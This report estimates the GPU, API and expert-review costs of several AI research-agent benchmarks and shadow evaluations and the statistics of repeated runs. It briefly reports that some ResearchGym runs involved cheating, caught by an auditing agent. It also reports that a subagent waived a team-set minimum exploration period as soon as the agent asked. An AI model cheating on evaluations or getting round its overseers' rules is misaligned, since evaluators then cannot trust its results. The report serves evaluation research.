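Scores have risen quickly since these costs were published. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, up from 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 32.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2%, but gives no costs for either. The API costs in the table above are therefore for agents that no longer score highest, and can't be assumed to apply to newer ones.

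*TrainExplorer* also introduces its own agent, which scores 39.0% with the model GLM-5.2. The agent chooses training methods from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one part of the training process at a time. The test set-up is close to the original, with 28 pairs, ten hours per pair and one 80 GB GPU, so the maximum is again 280 GPU-hours. The ten hours include choosing the methods, but the library was collected beforehand.

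*TrainExplorer* reuses published results for nine general-purpose agents. Running the benchmark once with each agent would have taken up to 2,520 H100-hours in total, or $6,300 before token costs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also takes all the scores on its *PostTrainBench* page from the public leaderboard.

The experiments that remove one component of the TrainExplorer agent use only the smallest base model, Qwen3-1.7B, which reduces a pass to seven runs and at most 70 GPU-hours ($175). Removing the planning step lowers the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change-at-a-time rule lowers it by 3.6. Both effects are plausible, but they were measured on one small model, and Opus 4.5's scores varied by about as much between passes on the full benchmark.

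The agent's developers scored each finished model three times and averaged the results. This uses much less GPU time than three passes through the benchmark because the models don't have to be trained again. If each evaluation takes 15 minutes, the two extra rounds of scoring add 14 GPU-hours, while two extra passes could add 560. But repeated scoring only reduces the noise in the test itself, and can't show whether the agent would find an equally good training method on a second attempt.

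That noise can also make extra hours look more useful than they are. In one comparison, the agent's best AIME score rose from 13.3% after five hours to 33.3% after ten, or from four to ten correct answers out of 30, while two other agents did not improve after the first five hours. But when the team scored the finished models three times, the highest AIME average for any of the four base models was 26.7%, so at least some of the late gain probably came from a lucky evaluation.

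## ResearchGym and other benchmarks built for one GPU

PostTrainBench gives each run a single GPU, but one pass can still take 280 H100-hours. ResearchGym instead started with a limit on each run's hardware and time, then looked for research papers whose experiments would fit.

### Choosing papers by their hardware

Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that received special recognition at 2025 conferences. A language model extracted each paper's requirements, and filters removed papers without public code or data and papers that needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory. This left 90 papers, and the team picked five of them by hand.

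The manual check removed papers that ran on a small GPU but trained for days, papers that relied on paid language models, and papers with datasets over 300 GB. One rejected paper used language models with about 7 billion parameters, which exceeded the memory limit. Compressing the models would have made them fit but changed the scores that agents had to beat.

In one of the five remaining tasks, an image classifier has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. In another, the agent changes how a language model splits up scientific text, so that chemical names stay in one piece. The other three involve matching images with captions, explaining a model's predictions about time series, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning. Each task has several sub-tasks, 39 in total, which mostly test the same method on different data. The agent is supposed to finish one primary sub-task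 first.

None of ResearchGym's tasks needs more than 12 GB of GPU memory, although the experiments ran on an 80 GB A100. Garikaparthi and colleagues argue that a bigger GPU would speed up experiments but not raise scores much. That is doubtful when runs have a time limit. Their main agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and it would probably have completed fewer with a slower GPU.

### What 15 runs cost

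ResearchGym's main experiment ran GPT-5 in a simple scaffold three times on each of the five tasks. Each of the 15 runs was limited to 12 hours and $10 in API charges. ResearchGym estimates that the whole benchmark costs over $300 in API credits and $360 in A100 time, or about $660 in total.

The API figure is twice the $150 that 15 runs could cost under the $10 cap, probably because some runs had higher limits. The best run on each task got another $10 and 12 hours, and commercial scaffolds had $20 and 24 hours from the start. With a $20 limit, 15 runs could cost up to $300.

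The $360 is harder to trace because the paper gives no hourly price. It could be 180 hours at $2 an hour, 240 at $1.50 or 360 at $1. The table uses the $2 rate.

| What the evaluator runs | A100-hours | API cap | GPUs at $2 an hour | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, standard limits | 60 | $50 | $120 | $170 |
| Three passes, standard limits | 180 | $150 | $360 | $510 |
| Three passes plus the five extensions | 240 | $200 | $480 | $680 |
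| Three passes, 24 hours and $20 for every run | 360 | $300 | $720 | $1,020 |

The GPU price affects the total cost about as much as the limits do. With 24 hours per run, the GPUs alone would cost $540 at $1.50 an hour and $1,260 at $3.50.

The measured API bill was below the cap, averaging $4.31 per run for work on the primary sub-task, or about $65 for all 15 runs. This leaves out the other sub-tasks, so the full API cost of the main experiment was between $65 and $150. Costs varied widely by task, with caption matching at $9.66 per run, close to the cap, and reinforcement learning at $1.62.

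For GPT-5, $10 could buy about 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens, or 25 cents per million on average. The price is probably this low because most of the input came from the cache.

Checking for cheating added little to the cost. A second GPT-5 agent read the logs and files from each run for an average of 59 cents, so auditing 15 runs would cost about $9. People then reviewed the verdicts. Every run the agent called suspicious had involved cheating, but the agent may have missed other cases.

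### What a spending cap does to a run

The API cap makes the maximum bill predictable, but it can also end a run early. In a side experiment, the agent received a hint about the original paper's method. It spent its $10 in about five hours on the image classification task and in 3.2 hours on the chemical names task. Stopping early saved GPU time, but it left the agent less than half of its 12 hours to train models.

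The main runs typically stayed under the cap, since waiting for training uses few tokens. For the same reason, the cap doesn't stop an agent that keeps waiting after training has stalled. In one run with Claude Code, training stalled at 12:57. The agent was still waiting at 22:13, after checking the unchanged log at least six times and deciding that the output was probably delayed. At $2 an hour, that wait of over nine hours would cost more than $18 in GPU time, nearly twice the standard API cap, and only the time limit could have ended it.

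A $10 cap also lets a model with cheap tokens try more ideas than one with expensive tokens, so a price cut could raise a model's score without any change to the model. The scores show what an agent can achieve for $10, but they are a poor measure of which model is better at research.

The spending cap is harder to enforce in Claude Code and Codex, which report spending only at the end of a turn. A turn may include many steps, so a run can exceed the cap before anyone notices. In their own scaffold, Garikaparthi and colleagues could check spending after every message.

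### One success in 15 runs

The agent beat the strongest existing method in one of the 15 runs, on the task about explaining time series predictions. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement, which appears to be the average of the results on two versions of the metric. The agent scored 31% higher than the existing method on one version and 8% lower on the other. It also beat the withheld method from the original paper on the first version and lost to it on the second.

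Fifteen runs are too few to say how often this agent succeeds. If every run had the same chance of success, one success in 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32%. Ten passes, or 50 runs, would cost up to $1,700 at the standard limits. If 3 of those runs succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 1% and 17%.

More time per run didn't improve results. The five extensions could have cost up to $170, and the agent spent most of the extra time on retries. Scores usually levelled off after about nine hours. Stopping there would save 45 A100-hours, or $90, over the 15 runs, but it would leave little margin for some of them. One run on the chemical names task reached its best result after 8 hours and 52 minutes.

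The low budget also limits the kinds of research the benchmark covers. ResearchGym leaves out medical imaging, video and speech because such tasks often need special hardware and large data transfers. It also doesn't test systems in which several agents work together, because these cost too much on long tasks. The 24 GB limit probably also rules out much of the research on large language models, and many people want to know whether agents can do that research.

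### 1GC-7RC: seven hours for one pass

Shortening the runs saves much more than choosing small experiments alone. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) limits each task to 40 to 120 minutes on one A100. The seven tasks include training a small language model on Shakespeare, classifying images and predicting which molecules inhibit HIV. The agent gets a working training script and tries to improve the model's score, which a fixed program computes.

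One pass takes at most 420 minutes, or seven A100-hours, which cost $14 at $2 an hour. Each agent made five passes, so its GPU time cost up to $70. The seven agents made 245 runs in total and used at most 245 A100-hours, which cost $490. Kampa and colleagues don't report token use or API charges. These charges could easily exceed the GPU cost, because an average of $2 in tokens per run would already match it.

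Codex with GPT-5.5 used about half of its allotted time, while the other agents typically used all of theirs. It trained several small models at once, combined them and stopped when the combination scored well. Its five passes took about 18 A100-hours, worth $36, and it had the best average score on three of the seven tasks. The four leading agents improved on the starting scripts by an average of 28.1% to 30.2%, which is too close to rank them confidently after five passes. The weakest agent was clearly behind, with an average improvement of 18.8%.

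Short runs also limit the compute lost to failures. Only six of the 245 runs ended without a valid score, and each can have wasted at most two GPU-hours.

The time limits shaped the tasks, however. Agents have to train their models from scratch in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, labelling every pixel in an image, they may start from an existing model because training a competitive one from scratch would take too long. Kampa and colleagues list image generation, reinforcement learning, speech and work on several GPUs as possible additions, and they want more passes when computing becomes cheaper.

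The benchmark tests whether an agent can quickly build a decent model for a familiar problem, but not whether it would notice a stalled experiment after nine hours or change direction when its first idea fails on the second day.

### AIRS-Bench: ten passes with 24-hour runs

A benchmark that runs on one GPU can still be expensive. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 tasks from published papers, with 24 hours per run on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The agent gets no starting code and must try to match the best published result. One pass through all 20 tasks takes up to 480 H200-hours.

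Lupidi and colleagues say the cost of each run makes it difficult to do enough runs for statistically significant results, but they ran each agent on each task at least ten times. Ten passes take up to 4,800 H200-hours, which would cost $12,000 even at the H100's price of $2.50 an hour.

The experiment tested 14 agents, so its maximum is 67,200 H200-hours, or $168,000. The real figure was probably much lower, because six agents could propose only one solution per run and didn't need the full day. The other eight could keep improving their solutions, and the maximum for their runs alone is 38,400 hours, or $96,000. If the open models ran on separate GPUs, that would add to the cost.

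| Benchmark | Tasks | Time limit per run | GPU | Passes per agent | GPU-hours per pass | GPU-hours for all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1GC-7RC | 7 | 40–120 minutes | A100 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| ResearchGym | 5 | 12 hours | A100 | 3 | 60 | 180 |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | 24 hours | H200 | at least 10 | 480 | 4,800 |

Ten passes cost 3.3 times as much as three and reduce the random error in an average score by 45%. The extra passes help more with finding rare successes. If an agent can beat the best published result on a task in one run out of ten, three runs have a 27% chance of including at least one such success, and ten runs have a 65% chance. Agents in AIRS-Bench beat the published result at least once on four of the 20 tasks, and fewer runs might have missed some of these successes.

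Even ten passes weren't enough to rank the best agents. The top three averaged 0.402, 0.400 and 0.391, on a scale where 0 is the worst result from any run and 1 is the best published result. Many runs also produced no usable score. The paper gives the share of valid submissions as 55.1% in one place and 59.3% in another. A failed run can use as much GPU time as a successful one.

The main saving came from limiting the number of tasks. Lupidi and colleagues built about 100 and kept 20, partly so the benchmark would stay manageable. A pass over 100 tasks would take up to 2,400 H200-hours. The researchers gave every task the same limits on time and computing power, though they suspect some of the 20 would have benefited from more. They acknowledge that these limits may have affected the results.

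### Budgets of earlier benchmarks

Garikaparthi and colleagues compare ResearchGym with many earlier benchmarks by GPU memory, time and budget per task. The table shows the entries closest to machine learning research. A dash means they list no figure.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | GPU memory | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | improves machine learning code | 48 GB or more | 5 h | about $5 |
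| MLE-bench | enters old Kaggle competitions | 24 GB | 24 h | – |
| RE-Bench | does research engineering | 640 GB | 8–32 h | about $123 |
| MLRC-Bench | works on research competitions | 48 GB or more | 5 h | about $2 |
| SUPER | sets up and runs research code | – | 30 min | – |
| CORE-Bench | reproduces results with existing code | 16 GB | 2 h | about $4 |
| PaperBench | rebuilds a paper's experiments | 24 GB | 12 h | about $466 |
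| EXP-Bench | carries out experiments from papers | 2 to over 640 GB | – | – |
| MLGym | improves models for varied tasks | 640 GB | 30 min | about $1 |
| ResearchGym | invents a better method | 12 GB | 12–24 h | $10–20 |

The budget column leaves out GPU costs for other benchmarks as well as RE-Bench. Five hours of MLRC-Bench could cost $2 only if the GPU cost less than 40 cents an hour and the tokens were free. Adding A100 time at $2 an hour raises ResearchGym's budget from $10–20 to $34–68. PaperBench's budget rises only to $484. The missing figure for MLE-bench is about $73 with o1-preview.

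The 640 GB figure for RE-Bench is too high if six H100s, which have 480 GB in total, are enough for its most demanding environment. Other papers also give different time limits for some of these benchmarks. Lupidi and colleagues put PaperBench among those that take less than an hour, but Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours. Kampa and colleagues say MLAgentBench has no strict time limit, while the table gives five hours.

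The disagreement over MLGym affects cost more. The table's 30 minutes on eight 80 GB GPUs would cost $10 at the H100 price, ten times the listed budget. Lupidi and colleagues say MLGym's tasks take one to 12 hours, which would cost $20 to $240 on the same hardware. But they also ran their own tasks with MLGym's software on a single H200, so the software itself doesn't need eight GPUs.

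## Week-long trials on unpublished research questions

In ResearchGym, the agent tries to beat methods from published papers, and ordinary code scores the attempt. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended test, called a shadow evaluation. The agent gets the main research question of an unpublished paper, works on it for six days and writes a paper. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

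The team ran two of these evaluations in mid-2026, using questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Each agent spent less than half of its API budget.

### Two questions and their budgets

David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute supplied the Personas question. A persona is a stable pattern of behaviour that a language model shows. The question is whether researchers can break a persona into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

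Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto supplied the question about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data differ from the reference data in a way that makes the model less accurate, but not when the difference is harmless.

Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 at its extra-high reasoning setting in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The agent had a virtual machine with web access and could rent GPUs. It could also hand work to subagents, which are other instances of the model, each with its own context.

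Each run had $3,000 for API charges, plus a GPU budget of $500 for Personas or $100 for TabPFN. The team based the GPU budgets on the original authors' estimates of what one question from their paper would need. The authors themselves used far more GPU time for their training runs and worked on their papers for much longer than six days.

The original deadline was 120 hours. As it approached, both agents had submitted drafts, along with a list of what they would do with more time. Their own review subagents rated the drafts "Weak Reject". The team added 24 hours to see how good the papers could get.

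### Less than half of the API budget

| | Personas: budget | Personas: spent | TabPFN: budget | TabPFN: spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tokens | $3,000 | $1,130 | $3,000 | $1,235 |
| GPUs | $500 | $392 | $100 | $69 |
| Paid review tool | $60 | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| Total | $3,560 | $1,582 | $3,160 | $1,304 |

The budgets are maximums, while the token and GPU costs are measured. The two runs cost a total of $2,886, or 43% of their combined $6,720 budget. The total excludes the virtual machines, for which the team gives no price.

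The $3,000 in the headline of R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* is the budget, which was 2.5 times the average token cost. The article reports the actual API spending further down.

The GPU budgets were better estimates, since the agents used 78% and 69% of them. At $2 per A100-hour, $392 buys 196 hours and $69 buys about 35. GPUs made up a quarter of the Personas bill and a twentieth of the TabPFN bill, compared with 70–90% of the cost in most of METR's $10,000 speedrun runs.

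The agents could check their remaining money and time at any moment, and Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use up their budgets. But Opus 4.8 averaged only about $8 an hour in tokens over the 144 hours. At that rate, $3,000 would have lasted around 15 days. One of them stopped with seven hours still on the clock and called its work finished, although its review subagent had just turned the paper down once more.

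The team suspects that the agents misjudge how much they can do in a few hours because they learned from text written by people, who can't reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

The agents also cut short their exploration, the stage when extra experiments might have mattered most. In the Personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The team had set a minimum of 48 hours before writing could begin, but a critic subagent could waive this rule, and it did the first time the agent asked. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for couldn't exist, and revised it through ten rounds of self-review, each ending in "Weak Reject".

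### Whether a larger budget would help

The team thinks more time or money would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. Neither agent had used all the time and money it had, and the reviewers mostly objected to the agents' reasoning and their choice of data and experiments.

Nguyen and Africa each raised a problem that a bigger GPU budget doesn't fix. Nguyen's main complaint was that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Africa criticised the Personas agent for training a model on text typical of a trait and then measuring the results by counting words typical of that trait, which could make the agent's control over the model look better than it was.

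The extra 24 hours tested the same claim on a small scale. The Personas agent used some of them for a nine-hour trial of a new method on three A100s, which would cost $54 at $2 per GPU-hour. The method failed. The TabPFN agent's last self-review was another "Weak Reject".

An unspent budget shows only that a higher limit would have changed little. An agent forced to keep working might still do better, as o1 did on PaperBench when the scaffold stopped it from finishing early.

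Using more tokens at each step did help. In two pilot runs on the same questions, the team used Opus 4.8 without reasoning, which produces fewer tokens per step. Those agents skimmed the literature, wrote worse papers and finished within a few days. The team thought the results were too weak to send to the original authors. It doesn't report what the pilots cost, so we don't know how much more the better results cost.

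### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

The team repeated the TabPFN question with another agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold, under the same time and API budgets. This set-up made it much harder for the agent to leave money unspent. The model ran at its "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. Whenever it stopped with budget left, another instance of the model reviewed the draft and the scaffold sent the agent back to work.

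GPT-5.6 Sol used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent about $60 an hour, seven times the rate of Opus 4.8, which used $1,235 worth of tokens on the same question with the same limit. OpenAI donated the credits for the repeat, so the $3,000 is the value of the tokens, not what the team paid.

The agent's experiments were again too small, its paper made no new contribution, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The agent improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding and using a dataset whose data had changed in the real world. Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

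For GPT-5.6 Sol, though, money was part of the problem. The agent spent most of its budget trying out hypotheses and only then began to test a promising solution on a larger scale. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper and used them up in a couple of drafts. With another $3,000 it might have run adequate experiments, but it would still have needed a better idea. The case that money wasn't the constraint is therefore stronger for Opus 4.8.

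### Paying people to read

The original authors wrote the research question without hinting at a solution, advised on the budget, and reviewed the finished paper on a NeurIPS form. Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 ("Strong Reject").

The team doesn't say how many hours the reviews took. At $100 an hour, the rate Starace and colleagues assumed for human graders, an eight-hour review would cost $800. That is more than half the cost of the TabPFN run and about 12 times the $66 for PaperBench's model judge.

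Reading the logs probably took much longer than reviewing the papers. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on it, which at the same rate would be worth more than $10,000, or over three times what the two main runs cost. An evaluator who only wants a verdict could skip this work, but the team learned from the logs that the agents had abandoned their best ideas within a day and hadn't hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result.

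Engineering adds to the labour cost. The team went through several versions of the scaffold and worked around a bug that crashed the agent's sessions 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Published costs usually omit this work. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting the work of building and maintaining the infrastructure.

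A cheap judge would save some of the experts' time, and the agents had access to several candidates. The free Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting all four drafts it saw, two from each run, but the experts later rejected both final papers. The agents took these lenient verdicts too seriously and cited them in their final reports.

The review subagents did better. They rejected every draft and raised many of the experts' objections, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. They were also slightly too generous, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Because they never saw a good paper, we can't tell whether they recognise quality or just reject everything. Having them review the original authors' own papers would have been an inexpensive way to check.

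PaperBench can rely on a model judge because its rubrics list in advance what counts as success. Such a rubric is much harder to write for an open question, where a good answer may be one that nobody expected. Shadow evaluations therefore still need an expert's time, at least for now.

### Two papers and no repeats

The team never repeated a main run with the same agent, question and conditions, so it can't say how much of either result was luck.

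Before the experiment, twelve of the team's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Their median estimate was 30%. At that rate, two papers would both be rejected 49% of the time, so two rejections are only weak evidence against the forecast. Ten rejections out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is below 3%.

Ten runs at the average price of the first two would cost about $14,400. Reading the logs at 50 hours per run would take 500 hours, worth $50,000 at $100 an hour. The team may well have been short of people rather than credits, since the $3,834 left in the two budgets could have paid for a second run on each question.

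Suitable questions are also scarce, because each one requires researchers who have just finished a good paper and are willing to share it before publication. The questions expire once the paper is published. The Personas paper is now public, so an agent with web access could look up its answer. A Kaggle competition in MLE-bench can be reused for years, but testing next year's agents this way will require new questions, and results on different questions are hard to compare.

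The choice of graders may also have biased the reviews. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and because they had answered the same questions themselves, they may have preferred their own approach. In a side note to his review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his. He may be right, but readers can't easily tell whether that judgment reflects his expertise or his attachment to his own work.

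Kirgis and colleagues accept these weaknesses because they consider the alternatives worse for this purpose. Benchmarks with automatic scoring only cover narrow tasks with a checkable result, while much of AI research is deciding what to try and when to give up. Blind peer review would hide who wrote the paper, but the team considers its quality poor and its reviewers often badly matched to the papers. The original authors, by contrast, have spent months on the question and can recognise a familiar dead end.

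The team also argues that the evidence goes beyond two verdicts, because the same failures appeared in the pilots, the main runs and the repeat with a different model and scaffold. This makes a freak result less likely, though it doesn't show how agents would do on other kinds of research question. The people who identified the failures also had a known position, as some of the core team have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely any time soon. The team published the logs and reviews so that others can check its reading, and it wants people who disagree to join the core team for future evaluations.

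They plan to repeat shadow evaluations regularly, with more papers and newer models. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the same group defends such expensive tests as an early warning, because what agents can do only at great cost today may soon be widespread.

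## How cost grows with task length, repeated trials and hardware

One pass of the benchmarks covered so far costs from $14 in GPU time to about $10,000. The table uses hourly prices of $1.50 for an A10, $2 for an A100 and $2.50 for an H100. It also uses the A10 price for the H20 and the H100 price for the H200, because better figures weren't available.

| Case | Tasks | Time and GPUs per run | GPU-hours per pass | GPU cost | API cost | Grading | Total | Basis |
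|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, o1-preview | 75 | 24 h, one A10 | 1,800 | $2,700 | $2,800 | script | $5,500 | GPUs maximum, tokens measured |
| PaperBench, o1 | 20 | 12 h, one A10 | 242 | $363 | $8,000 | $1,320 | $9,683 | GPUs maximum, tokens expected, grading from average use |
| PaperBench, AiScientist with GLM-5 | 20 | 24 h, one H20 | 480 | $720 | $244 | $832 | $1,796 | GPUs maximum, the rest as published |
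| PaperBench Code-Dev, o1 | 20 | about 6 h, no GPU | 0 | $0 | $4,000 | $200 | $4,200 | expected |
| RE-Bench, 2024 models | 7 | 8 h, one to six H100s | 56–336 | $140–840 | $861 | mostly script | $1,001–1,701 | GPUs maximum, tokens measured |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1 | up to 120 h, 32 H100s | up to 3,840 | $7,000–9,000 | $1,000–3,000 | re-runs, probably extra | up to $10,000 | spending limit |
| PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 10 h, one H100 | 280 | $700 | $600–750 | not reported | $1,300–1,450 | GPUs maximum, tokens as published |
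| PostTrainBench, GPT-5.2 | 28 | 10 h, one H100 | 280 | $700 | under $35 | not reported | under $735 | GPUs maximum, tokens as published |
| ResearchGym, GPT-5 | 5 | 12 h, one A100 | 60 | $120 | $50 | script | $170 | maximum |
| 1GC-7RC | 7 | 40–120 min, one A100 | 7 | $14 | not reported | script | $14 plus tokens | maximum |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | 24 h, one H200 | 480 | $1,200 | not reported | not reported | $1,200 plus tokens | maximum |
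| Shadow evaluation, Personas | 1 | 144 h, GPUs rented as needed | about 196 | $392 | $1,130 | $60 tool, plus an expert | $1,582 | measured |
| Shadow evaluation, TabPFN | 1 | 144 h, GPUs rented as needed | about 35 | $69 | $1,235 | an expert | $1,304 | measured |

Only the totals for the two shadow evaluations are based entirely on actual spending, and they omit the experts' time. Most of the other totals assume the maximum GPU time.

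Across benchmarks, the time limit is a poor guide to what a run costs. A 24-hour run on MLE-bench with o1-preview costs $73, while a 12-hour run on PaperBench with o1 costs $484. Per hour of agent time, ResearchGym and MLE-bench cost about $3, PostTrainBench with Opus 4.6 about $5, the shadow evaluations $9 to $11, RE-Bench $18 to $30, PaperBench with o1 $40, and a five-day, $10,000 speedrun run about $83. The choice of model and the number of GPUs account for most of these differences. Within a single benchmark, longer runs cost more, and the API bill can grow faster than the run time.

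### Task length

GPU cost grows in proportion to run time. Each extra hour per run adds 75 A10-hours to a pass of MLE-bench, or about $113. The cost of grading may not grow, since PaperBench's judge applies the same rubric to a one-hour submission as to a 36-hour one.

Tokens are different because a scaffold that works in one continuous session resends the whole record at every turn (one command and its result). If each turn adds a tokens to the record, then over T turns the model reads

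a × (1 + 2 + … + T) = a × T × (T + 1) / 2

tokens. At 2,000 tokens a turn, 100 turns come to about 10 million input tokens and 200 turns to about 40 million. Doubling the number of turns quadruples the input.

Some scaffolds don't need to extend one long conversation. In MLE-bench, o1-preview read 8.5 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 58 in the average RE-Bench run. The ratio is probably low because o1-preview used AIDE, a scaffold that Chan and colleagues describe as searching a tree of candidate solutions.

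Prompt caching makes the rereading much cheaper by letting the provider process only the new text at each turn. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to the cache, and $0.20 per million tokens read from it.

Context compression limits the growth itself. When the record reaches a certain size, the model writes a summary and continues from there. Suppose the scaffold does this every 50 turns and each summary is 10,000 tokens long. At Opus 5.5's prices, the input then costs:

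| Turns | Input tokens without compression | No caching | Caching | Caching and compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million | $40 | $3 | $2 |
| 200 | 40 million | $161 | $10 | $5 |
| 500 | 251 million | $1,002 | $55 | $13 |

The last column includes the cost of writing the summaries. The model's other output would add about $1 per 100 turns to every column if it writes 500 tokens a turn.

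Caching cuts the cost by over 90%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. With caching alone, the average turn costs 3 cents in a 100-turn run and 11 cents in a 500-turn run, so an hour of the agent's work costs more in a longer task. With compression, the average stays between 2 and 3 cents.

A compressed summary can leave out something the agent needs later, as may have happened to GPT-5.1 Codex Max on PostTrainBench. Compression would save less than a dollar in a 100-turn run, so it hardly seems worth the risk.

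Some models also cost more per token when requests are long, which is another reason to keep the record short. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a request is longer than 100,000 tokens, including cached text. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the agent would pass this limit after 50 turns.

Caches also expire, which is a particular problem for research agents. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes at the standard rate, and training a model often takes longer. If the record has grown to 200,000 tokens, rereading it costs 4 cents while it is still cached, but storing it again after the cache expires costs $1. An agent that checks a training job every ten minutes for five hours would spend $30 on storing the record again. A one-hour cache costs more to fill ($8 per million tokens) but would bring the total below $10, even if the agent had to refill it every hour.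 Having the scaffold wake the agent only when the job ends would cost even less.

With this much rereading, the ordinary input price can be misleading. *Prompt Caching*, a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists cache prices for many providers. The last two columns show the input cost of the 200-turn run at these prices, without compression.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | 200 turns, no caching | 200 turns, caching |
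|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $80 | $20.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $322 | $19.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $322 | $11.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $161 | $9.96 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $80 | $8.76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $0.006 | $12 | $0.36 |

Grok 4.7's input price is a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it would cost slightly more here because its discount for cached text is smaller. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for new text and the same for cached text, so the difference between them shrinks as runs get longer. Real bills would also depend on how many tokens each model uses.

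In shorter runs, output can still be the largest part of the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the tokens used by coding agents and priced them at the rates for Kimi K3, an open model. Cached input made up 90–94% of the tokens but only 27–38% of the cost, while output made up about 3% of the tokens and half the cost. On MLE-bench, cache reads account for almost all of the API cost. This difference is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, since in the Opus 5.5 example, rereading the record costs as much as everything else combined after about 100 turns, and more after that.

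### Repeated trials

Cost also rises in proportion to the number of passes, but the uncertainty in the average score falls only with the square root of that number, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many passes.

MLE-bench is a good place to see what this means in practice, because Chan and colleagues made so many passes. o1-preview's medal rate of 16.9% has a standard error of 1.1 points over 16 passes. A single pass therefore typically differed from the average by

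1.1 × √16 = 4.4 points

Chance alone would produce about this much variation. If the agent had a 16.9% chance of a medal in each of the 75 competitions, the standard deviation between passes would be √(0.169 × 0.831 / 75), or 4.3 percentage points.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether one agent is better than another by 3 points. A common standard asks for 80% power at the 5% level. If the 3-point difference is real, the experiment should detect it at least four times out of five, and if there is no difference, it should report one at most 5% of the time. When both agents have the same spread σ and the difference is δ, each agent needs

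n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

passes. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With σ = 4.4 and δ = 3, n is 33.8, so each agent needs 34 passes. At $5,500 a pass, that costs $187,000 per agent, or $374,000 for the comparison.

| Difference to detect | Passes per agent | Maximum A10-hours per agent | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 7,200 | $22,000 |
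| 6 points | 9 | 16,200 | $49,500 |
| 3 points | 34 | 61,200 | $187,000 |
| 1 point | 304 | 547,200 | $1,672,000 |

Most developers make three passes or fewer. With three passes per agent, an evaluator can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between two agents, but only if they already know how much scores vary from pass to pass. If they have to estimate that variation from the same six passes, the smallest difference they can reliably detect rises to about 13 points.

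Reusing a published score saves the cost of running the other agent, but it limits the precision of the comparison. If the published score comes from three passes, its standard error is 2.5 points, and more passes with the new agent don't reduce that error. Even with unlimited passes, the evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

These calculations account only for chance variation between passes over the same 75 competitions. More passes can't show whether the better agent would also win on other competitions.

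PaperBench scores vary much less between passes than MLE-bench scores. Starace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.7 points for o1 after three passes, which implies a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Part of the reason for the low variation must be that PaperBench gives partial credit, whereas a run on MLE-bench either wins a medal or doesn't. Three or four passes per agent should be enough to detect a 3-point difference, though a standard deviation estimated from three passes is rough. At o1's prices, those passes cost $29,000 to $39,000 per agent. A pass costs more than on MLE-bench, but comparing two agents costs about a fifth as much because it takes fewer passes.

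The EvalEval Coalition says in a Hugging Face article that eight passes of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent. This is reasonable for o1 but not for PaperBench in general. At $9,683 per pass, eight passes come to about $77,500, but $64,000 of that is based on Starace and colleagues' estimate of $400 in tokens for each o1 run. If the true token cost per run were 4% lower, the total would fall below $75,000. With AiScientist and GLM-5, eight passes would cost about $14,400.

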